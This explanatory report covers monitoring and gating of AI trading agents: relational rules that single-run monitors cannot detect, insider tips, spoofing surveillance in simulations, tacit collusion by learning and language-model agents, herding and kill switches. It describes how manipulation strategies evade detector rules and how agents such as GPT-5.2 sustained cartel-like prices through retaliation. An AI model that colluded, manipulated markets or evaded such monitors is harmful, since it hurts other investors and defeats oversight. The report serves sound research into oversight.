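Even a perfect judge that sees everything in a run can't check some rules from that run alone. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that schedules meetings. The user lets it share which times are free, but not why the other times are busy. In one run, a busy time is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free times are the same, but the busy time is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is fine by itself, and only comparing the runs shows that the confidential reason may have affected the choice.

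A rule like this is a relational property, because a violation shows only when someone compares two or more possible runs. For a run *t*, let *p(t)* be the information that the agent may use and *o(t)* what it does. The rule is that, for every two runs *t* and *t′* that the agent might produce,

if *p(t)* = *p(t′)*, then *o(t)* = *o(t′)*.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of such a rule. A single run always equals itself, so on its own it satisfies the rule. A monitor without false alarms can't flag a run that satisfies the rule, so it can't flag any run, no matter how intelligent the monitor is or how much of the run it sees.

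Schneider noted that rules about information flow can't be checked by looking at one run at a time, and that monitors said to enforce them actually enforce something stricter. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the designs of six guards for AI agents, and none of the guards compares runs.

Nine language models also judged the scheduling problem, in ten versions with three repetitions each. Given the actions of one run at a time, eight of them never blocked anything in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but also in one of 30 trials where nothing was wrong. Given both runs together, eight models flagged the problem in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17. The proof already ruled out reliable detection from one run, so the useful finding is that most current models can detect the problem when given both.

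To detect violations, the monitor can therefore accept false alarms or compare runs while the agent is working, or an auditor can rerun the agent afterwards with different secrets. Comparing runs doesn't give certainty either, because a language model may choose differently in two runs by chance. In 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues found no sign that the secret affected the agent's offers, so the rate of violations is below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

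### Insider dealing

Pandey and colleagues' theorem applies to insider dealing, which they do not discuss, if the rule is that a secret tip must not influence the agent's orders. Then *p(t)* is the public information and the customer's instructions, and *o(t)* is the list of orders.

Suppose ROAR has fallen by 2.2%, the agent has read a confidential email about a merger, and it buys two shares at $49. The agent followed the rule if it would have bought them anyway because of the price fall, and broke it if it would not have bought them without the email. The order and everything in the agent's context are the same in both cases, so a gate could not distinguish them even if it read the email, the order and the agent's stated reasons. In the 2023 experiment with GPT-4, the researchers knew about the tip because they had written it, but the purchase itself was ordinary.

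The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) defines insider trading as trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. Under the current text of Rule 10b5-1 (eCFR), a trade is generally "on the basis of" such information if the trader was aware of it when trading, even if it did not cause the trade.

A gate can check something close to this on a single run. If an email about ROAR's merger enters the agent's context at 10:00, the gate can refuse every ROAR order after 10:00. Schneider's paper contains a rule of the same form, which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Because the awareness test also covers trades that the tip did not cause, it turns a relational property into something close to a safety property. One defence under the awareness test also depends on the order of events,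 since it protects a trader who signed a binding contract for the trade before learning the secret.

The SEC's authority to define the offence this way is disputed. Horwich (2024), in *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid*, argues that critical parts of the rule are invalid. If the law required proof that the trader had used the information, a gate based on awareness would still prevent the offence, but more of the orders it refused would be lawful. The duty of trust or confidence is a separate difficulty because it depends on how the agent's owner got the information, which a list of orders doesn't show.

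Firms faced this problem with human traders long before language models. The version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) gives a firm a defence if the person who made the decision to trade was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent illegal trading. The rule mentions policies that restrict trades in the security and policies that keep the people who decide on trades from learning the information.

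The first policy is usually a restricted list, and a gate can apply it exactly. While ROAR is on the list, the gate refuses all orders for it, including the purchase that the customer's instruction would have triggered anyway. The firm accepts these false alarms in return for a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. But someone has to know about the merger to add ROAR to the list, and if the agent learns of it from a customer's email, the broker may never hear of it. The list may also be too narrow, because the agent could buy shares in a competitor likely to rise on the same news.

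The second policy, an information barrier, prevents the violation instead of detecting it. An agent that never receives the tip can't base an order on it, whatever its weights contain. Pandey and colleagues mainly argue for comparing runs and for audits afterwards, but they note that withholding the information also works. Their scheduling assistant, for example, could choose times from a calendar that shows only whether each slot is free. The assistant would then lose any legitimate benefit from seeing the rest of the calendar.

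A barrier may be easier to build for a language model than for a person, who might overhear something. The harness assembles everything the model reads, so an auditor can check in ordinary code which sources reach it. The barrier has to cover saved notes and messages from other agents as well as the customer's inbox. In a team like those that Onyame and colleagues tested, a barrier around only the deciding agent would fail if another agent passed on the tip. A refusal can also leak information, because an agent told that ROAR is on the restricted list may infer that the firm knows something about ROAR that the market doesn't.

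## Manipulation, collusion and herding by agents that obey their limits

A trading agent can obey every limit on its account and still harm other people in the market. The worst-case formula, max *L(a, m)*, measures only what the account's owner can lose. It leaves out the losses of investors who get a worse price because the agent's orders gave a false impression of demand, or because several agents stopped competing with each other. It also leaves out harm that no single agent causes, such as a crash that begins when thousands of agents sell the same stock at once.

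### Spoofing, and why intent matters

Traders watch the unfilled orders in the order book for signs of where the price is going. If buyers want many more shares than sellers are offering, the price is more likely to rise. A spoofer exploits this habit by displaying orders they mean to cancel before anyone can trade with them, hoping other traders will move their own prices in response.

A common measure of the balance is

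(*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*),

where *B* is the number of shares in buy orders and *A* the number in sell orders. With 3,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is zero. If someone adds buy orders for another 3,000 shares, it rises to 3,000/9,000, or about 0.33. Nandi and colleagues estimated how well this measure predicted the prices of five American stocks on one day in 2012. For Microsoft, which usually had a gap of one cent between the best bid and the best offer, an imbalance of 0.33 predicted a rise of about 0.08 cents over the next second. A spoofer would need to repeat the trick many times, or with many shares, to make much money from so small a move.

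American law on futures trading defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order is executed. The intent matters because honest traders cancel orders all the time. A market maker who offers ROAR at $49.02 will withdraw the offer if the price rises to $49.10. A spoofer's record could contain the same offer and the same cancellation. The difference is what the trader intended when placing the order, and a gate can't determine that from the order.

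Intent is even harder to establish when a language model places the orders. A customer who asks for the best available price may never have thought about cancelled orders, and the model's explanation of its own trades is weak evidence. A surveillance rule can only flag patterns that spoofers tend to produce, and somebody then has to investigate each alert.

### The TradeGauntlet simulations

In November 2026, Nandi and colleagues released TradeGauntlet, a simulated order book for testing gates and detectors together. One account trades one stock against simulated background orders. The simulator generates the random part of the price movements before trading starts, so the researchers can run the same market with and without a gate. They can also choose whether the background traders react to an imbalance in the book. To measure how much a strategy gains from moving the price, they compare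 the account's final wealth when the background traders react with its final wealth when they don't.

The simpler of the two gates refuses an order that is too large for the market, that would spread the account's orders over too many prices, or that would trade with one of the account's own orders. The aggregate gate also caps the total size of the account's unfilled orders on each side of the book, because a trader can split a large order to get around a limit on single orders. Three of the detector's rules flag patterns associated with spoofing, and a fourth flags any self-match, a trade in which the account is both buyer and seller. A self-match can mislead other traders because the market reports a trade even though no shares have changed hands.

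Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. In half of the sessions, the task was to buy 40 lots of the stock cheaply. In the other half, the model acted as a market maker and had to keep its position within 30 lots. Some prompts contained a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Neither model set off an alert in the buying task. The table shows the market-making sessions without a gate and with the aggregate gate. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the number of lots bought and the number sold.

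| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 lots |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 lots |
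| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 lots |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 lots |

Every alert was a self-match, so neither model did anything that the rules would have flagged as spoofing. The gate eliminated the self-matches but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%, averaged over both prompts. Of the 89 orders that the gate refused, 63 would have put Sonnet's quotes at too many prices and only 16 would have matched its own orders. A gate that refused only self-matches would probably have reduced those fills much less.

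The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without a detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and adding it reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots per session with no detectable benefit. A broker therefore can't assume that a reminder that improves one model's conduct will be worth adding for another.

### When zero alerts is guaranteed in advance

Nandi and colleagues prove that, for the detector rule that adds up several displayed orders, a strict enough gate produces the zeros in the table whatever the agent does, so the zeros alone are not evidence of good conduct.

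Let *d* be the typical number of shares that other traders display at the best prices when an order arrives. The aggregate gate admits the order only if the account's unfilled orders on that side, including the new one, total at most *m* × *d*. When the account trades on the opposite side, the detector checks a group of the account's orders and raises an alert only if they still total at least *k* × *D*, where *D* is the largest *d* for any order in the group. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the detector can never raise this alert.

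When the gate admitted the last order in the group, the whole group totalled at most *m* × *d*, which is at most *m* × *D*. Fills and cancellations can only have shrunk the orders since then. When the account trades on the other side, the group therefore still totals at most *m* × *D*, which is less than the *k* × *D* needed for an alert.

Nandi and colleagues set *m* to 2 and *k* to 3. If other traders display 1,000 shares, the gate stops the account at 2,000, and the detector raises an alert only at 3,000. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so neither an honest agent nor a manipulative one would set off the alert. A script written to imitate manipulation set it off on all 40 price paths without the gate and on none with it. In another test, with the gate's separate limit on cancellations switched off, the script still kept about half of what it gained from moving the price.

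The gate also explains the zeros for self-matches, because it refuses any order that would cause one. Sonnet attempted 16 self-matches with the gate on. To learn about the agent, an auditor should therefore count refused orders as well as alerts, and run the agent in a simulator with the gate off.

### Strategies that the rules missed

The researchers also had a search program look for strategies that gained from moving the price without triggering the conduct rules. They ran 24 searches with different gates and market reactions, then tested each chosen strategy on 100 new price paths. The rules flagged none of the 2,400 sessions.

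A second detector, trained on examples, flagged all 2,400. It also wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions in which a large market maker traded legitimately. The detector had trained on the same family of strategies that the search drew from, and it relied heavily on one feature that those strategies all shared, so these results don't show that it would catch a different kind of manipulation.

Caps on displayed orders removed roughly 40% of the best gain the searches found. A cap half as large removed about 60% or more but shut the large market makers out almost entirely. But when the simulated traders ignored orders far from the best price, the larger cap removed at most 24% of the gain, and in one setting none.

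Despite this gain, the strategies lost money overall, because trading cost them more than they gained from moving the price. A large gain also isn't enough to identify a manipulator, because a patient, legitimate market maker benefited from the way prices reacted to its orders too, in some settings by more than any of the searched strategies did.

The simulated market has only one stock, three price levels of background orders on each side, and no competitors who adapt to what the account does. When the researchers replayed some of the strategies on real price movements without a gate, the rules flagged between 16 and 23 of 30 sessions. A new search on real prices reduced this to three or four, but in one case this sacrificed about 70% of the gain. In ABIDES, a separate simulator with more than 1,000 trading programs, larger displays moved the price no further than smaller ones, which suggests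 that TradeGauntlet overstates what large displays can earn. The experiments show that surveillance rules of this kind can miss manipulation, but they do not measure how often real agents attempt it.

### How trading programs can collude without communicating

Colluding traders do better by competing less. Suppose two traders both know that ROAR is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 100 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1. Both pay the price that results from their combined orders. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises by $8 and each makes $4 a share, or $1,600. Neither could do better by changing only their own order, so economists call this the competitive, or Nash, equilibrium.

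| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price rise | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| First trader cheats | 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If both traders hold back, each makes an eighth more profit. The price then reflects only half of the news instead of two-thirds, so anyone who sells ROAR that day gets $2 a share less. Either trader can make an extra $225 in one round by cheating, but a cartel normally survives because the other members punish a cheat. If the second trader responds by returning to 400 shares, the first makes $200 less in every later round than it would have by holding back, so after two of those rounds it has lost more than it gained.

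Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied whether programs could learn to hold back by themselves. Their market extends Albert Kyle's 1985 model. Two or more informed traders know what an asset is worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of their orders. The researchers added investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and made the market maker account for the cost of holding stock.

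The informed traders are Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Each program keeps a score for every order size in every situation, where the situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. After each round it updates the score of the order it has just placed:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best score in the next situation).

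The number *α* sets how much weight the program gives to its latest experience, and *ρ* sets how much weight it gives to future profits. At first the program often tries orders at random, and over time it increasingly chooses the one with the highest score. The programs never exchange messages, and nobody tells them that they have competitors.

The programs still earned profits above the competitive level across a wide range of markets, and Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happened. The first occurs when there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news, so the last price shows whether every program held back. The programs learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. The aggressive trading works as a punishment for whichever program caused the large move, even though none of them has a concept of punishment.

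When there is a lot of random trading, the programs can infer too little from the last price for this to work, but a learning error has the same result. Suppose a cautious order always earns $5, while an aggressive one earns $106 or loses $94 with equal probability, an average of $6. If the aggressive order's score starts at 6, *α* is 0.1 and we ignore future rounds, one loss lowers the score to 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 94 = −4. The program then chooses the cautious order and may never try the aggressive one often enough to correct the score. An initial gain would instead raise the score to 16, but the program would keep placing the order, and later losses would bring the score back down. Only the pessimistic error lasts, so all the programs become too cautious, and they all profit from it.

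Dou and colleagues call the first route collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the second collusion through "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative and the market less liquid, meaning orders of a given size moved the price more. The effect was stronger when there were fewer informed traders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and the programs have none. Regulators face a similar problem under competition law, because enforcement has focused on evidence of communication or shared intent. The objection seems strongest against the second route, which involves no punishment. But an investor who sold ROAR for $2 too little has lost the same amount whether or not the trading is called collusion.

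### Tests with language models

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copy a simulated market while it is running, make one trader cheat in the copy, and compare the two versions to see whether its rival punishes the cheating. In their version of Kyle's market, two Q-learning programs moved 86% of the way from the competitive order size to the cartel's. The rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. The cartel-like order sizes came from a learning error and disappeared when the programs also updated the scores of orders they had not placed. In a game where two firms set prices, however, Q-learning programs punished a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the cheat lost money.

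The language models that traded in this market without instructions to punish never did so, and they earned no more than they would have by competing normally. Some placed orders that looked like a cartel's, but these models had hardly adjusted their order sizes to the market. A trader who always buys 300 shares appears to be colluding in a market where competitors would buy 400, and appears reckless in a smaller market where they would buy 200. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, the open model Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a small market and 1.37 in a large one.

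GPT-5.2 came closer to real collusion when it set prices instead of trading. It matched a rival's 10% price cut in full, about two and a half times as much as a firm that only maximises its current profit would cut. Prices reached cartel-like levels in two of its eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its replies. Open models wrote about them in up to 16% of theirs but did not retaliate, so an auditor who searched the agents' notes for threats would have suspected some agents that did not retaliate.

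Training can also produce models whose prices look the same but which respond differently to a price cut. Tran and Yu trained one small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that regularly undercut it. When each model played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The models in the first pair didn't respond to a price cut, while those in the second matched it and made it unprofitable. This enforcement of high prices appeared in only four of nine training runs and failed against small cuts. The trained models were much smaller than the ones that brokers' customers use, so the results don't rule out collusion by larger models.

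Mixing different models does not always prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar pricing agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level, and differences between the agents generally weakened this effect. But a difference in model size alone could strengthen it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which simulated markets with five buyers and five sellers, also found that sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude. Letting the sellers message each other increased collusion, according to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

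A gate on one account can't detect any of this. The colluding trader buys 300 shares of ROAR instead of 400, and any cap that allows 400 also allows 300. The gate can refuse an order, but it can't make the agent compete by buying another 100 shares. The account's record doesn't contain the rival's orders or show what the rival would have done if the agent had bought more.

An exchange or a regulator can see both accounts, but if neither agent cheats on the cartel, the punishment that enforces it never happens, so there is no record of it. Tran and Yu's test works because it triggers that punishment. The test needs a copy of each agent and of the market, so an auditor could run it before the agents trade real money, but a gate could not run it during trading.

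### Herding among agents built on the same models

Herding means many traders do the same thing at the same time. A market can absorb the mistakes of individual traders if some buy too much while others buy too little. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news may make the same mistake, and then their errors add up.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. Take the part of each agent's order that the gap between the price and the true value doesn't explain. If its variance is *σ*² for a single agent and the average correlation between two agents is *ρ*, the variance of the average over *N* agents is

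(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term disappears as the number of agents *N* grows, but the second stays the same. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010 for a large group. Adding more models could therefore remove only about half the variance.

More capable models were also more alike in their unexplained behaviour, and models from the same provider were not detectably more alike than models from different providers. If that is right, having customers spread across several providers would offer less protection than it seems to. But the evidence is weaker than 21 separate observations would be, because the 21 pairs were formed from only seven models and so overlap.

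Acting alike helps when the agents are right. In a simulated market where they saw a good estimate of the stock's value, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. The researchers then told every agent in every round, through eight pieces of commentary in its context, that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error was then five to seven times as large with only language models in the market as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, so its orders on balance pushed the price away from the true value. Each sale could have passed a gate that checked the agent's cash, shares and losses.

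Identical models don't always act alike, though. A simulation from the European Central Bank, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, put AI investors in a fund that can suffer a run. Of 50 investors, 30 decide whether to take out their money now or stay until the end. Each share is worth $100 if the investor leaves immediately, but the fund has to sell $125 of assets to pay out $100. Anyone who stays receives

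200*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) dollars,

where *W* is the number of investors who leave and *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. If *θ* is 0.6 and nobody leaves, staying pays $120. If 20 others leave, it pays $100, the same as leaving. If all 29 others leave, it pays about $79. It is therefore best to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave.

The Q-learning investors all left when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. When the researchers added a chance that the fund would fail and pay nothing, the investors left far too often, even when the economy was strong. A few bad results had lowered their score for staying, and they rarely tried it again. A closely related learning error raised the programs' profits in Dou and colleagues' market, but this one caused a run that left the investors worse off.

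Thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, each with the same prompt and with randomness set to its minimum, split between leaving and staying when either could be sensible. Some copies predicted that the rest would stay, some predicted that the rest would leave, and some treated both choices as equally likely. ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the split to the prompt, which gave the models no reason to prefer one of these beliefs, so several answers seemed about equally likely. When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*, they all reasoned the same way and left if their estimate was too low.

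Together, these simulations suggest that agents on the same model are most likely to herd when something in their context, such as a false headline, points them all in one direction. Using the same model is not enough by itself. The simulation with R1 tested only one language model on a single decision, so it can't show how such agents would behave as a run develops over several days.

Retail agents still manage too little money to move the whole American market. In October 2026, the assets in Robinhood's agentic accounts were worth less than 2% of the shares that all its customers traded on an average day. But the agents could move a small company's stock much more if they all reacted to the same story.

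The gates could also make agents act alike. The gate for the $20,000 account always lets the agent sell shares it holds, but blocks purchases once the account has lost too much. If many accounts had such gates, a long fall in prices would leave many agents able to sell but not buy. Stop-loss rules would add further sales. Rules that protect each customer could therefore deepen the fall when many accounts use them.

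### What a market-wide kill switch would do

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, that agents which react similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their goals have drifted from the original ones. Trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she said this could change quickly. In discussing how central banks might respond, she raised the possibility of guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

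The Bank is studying the problem with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The partners want to identify what makes the agents behave alike and to test interventions.

The American stock market already has a circuit breaker that stops everyone from trading. Trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. A kill switch for agents would leave people free to trade, so brokers and exchanges would first have to know which orders came from agents. A broker can identify an agent that uses the broker's special connection, but an agent that logs in to the website with the customer's password looks like the customer.

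A switch that only stops an agent's orders doesn't remove the risk the agent has already taken. If the switch comes on when the agent has sold the $100 put in the earlier put spread but hasn't yet bought the protective one, the agent could lose $9,900 instead of $400.

| Effect on agents' orders | The agent with the unprotected put | The rest of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses new orders | Can't buy the protective put | Gets no new bids or offers from agents |
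| Also cancels unfilled orders | Loses any waiting order for the protective put | Loses the agents' existing bids and offers at once |
| Also closes all positions | Has to buy back the $100 put at the current price | Has to absorb many forced trades at once |
| Allows only orders that reduce the account's maximum loss | Can buy the protective put | Still faces sales by agents that hold shares |

A broker's switch could also stop other agents from closing their positions. A short seller couldn't buy the shares back as the price rose, and a market maker that had just bought 1,000 shares couldn't sell them. An agent might also hold shares at one broker and an offsetting position at another. If only one broker used its switch, the agent could close only its position at the other.

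Cancelling the agents' unfilled orders when many people want to sell can make prices fall further, which hurts sellers who have nothing to do with the agents. Suppose traders are bidding for 1,000 shares of ROAR at each of $49, $48 and $47, and agents placed half of the bids at each price. Someone who sells 1,500 shares pushes the price down to $48 and receives an average of $48.67. If the switch has removed the agents' bids, the same sale pushes the price down to $47, and the seller receives an average of $48.

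Closing every position automatically would be worse in a crash. If the agents mostly held shares, the switch would make them all sell at once, which is what it was supposed to prevent.

The rule in the last row of the table seems the most promising. A gate can check it by calculating the whole account's maximum loss before and after each order. Agents that own shares could still sell them, since selling also reduces their maximum loss, so a limit on how fast they sell might be necessary. That limit would keep some customers in a falling stock for longer.

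Deciding when to use the switch is also hard. In one part of Ross and colleagues' simulation, the stock's true value dropped from 120 to 90. Agents with accurate information sold, and the price fell to match. In the runs with false commentary, agents sold shares they should have bought. A switch that came on whenever many agents sold at once would stop both groups, and in the first case it would keep the price too high for anyone still buying.

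Traders may also react to a kill switch before anyone uses it. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the stock market early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. A language model that had read about a kill switch might do the same. The agents could also act together when trading resumed, because they would all have seen the same halt and the same news. Reconnecting them gradually might be safer.

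While the agents are disconnected, somebody else has to manage their positions. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes, and it would be just as unrealistic to expect every customer with an agent to log in within minutes and hedge by hand. A broker could ask customers in advance what to do with their positions in an emergency. But if most of them said to sell, the broker would have to spread out the sales or risk causing another crash.
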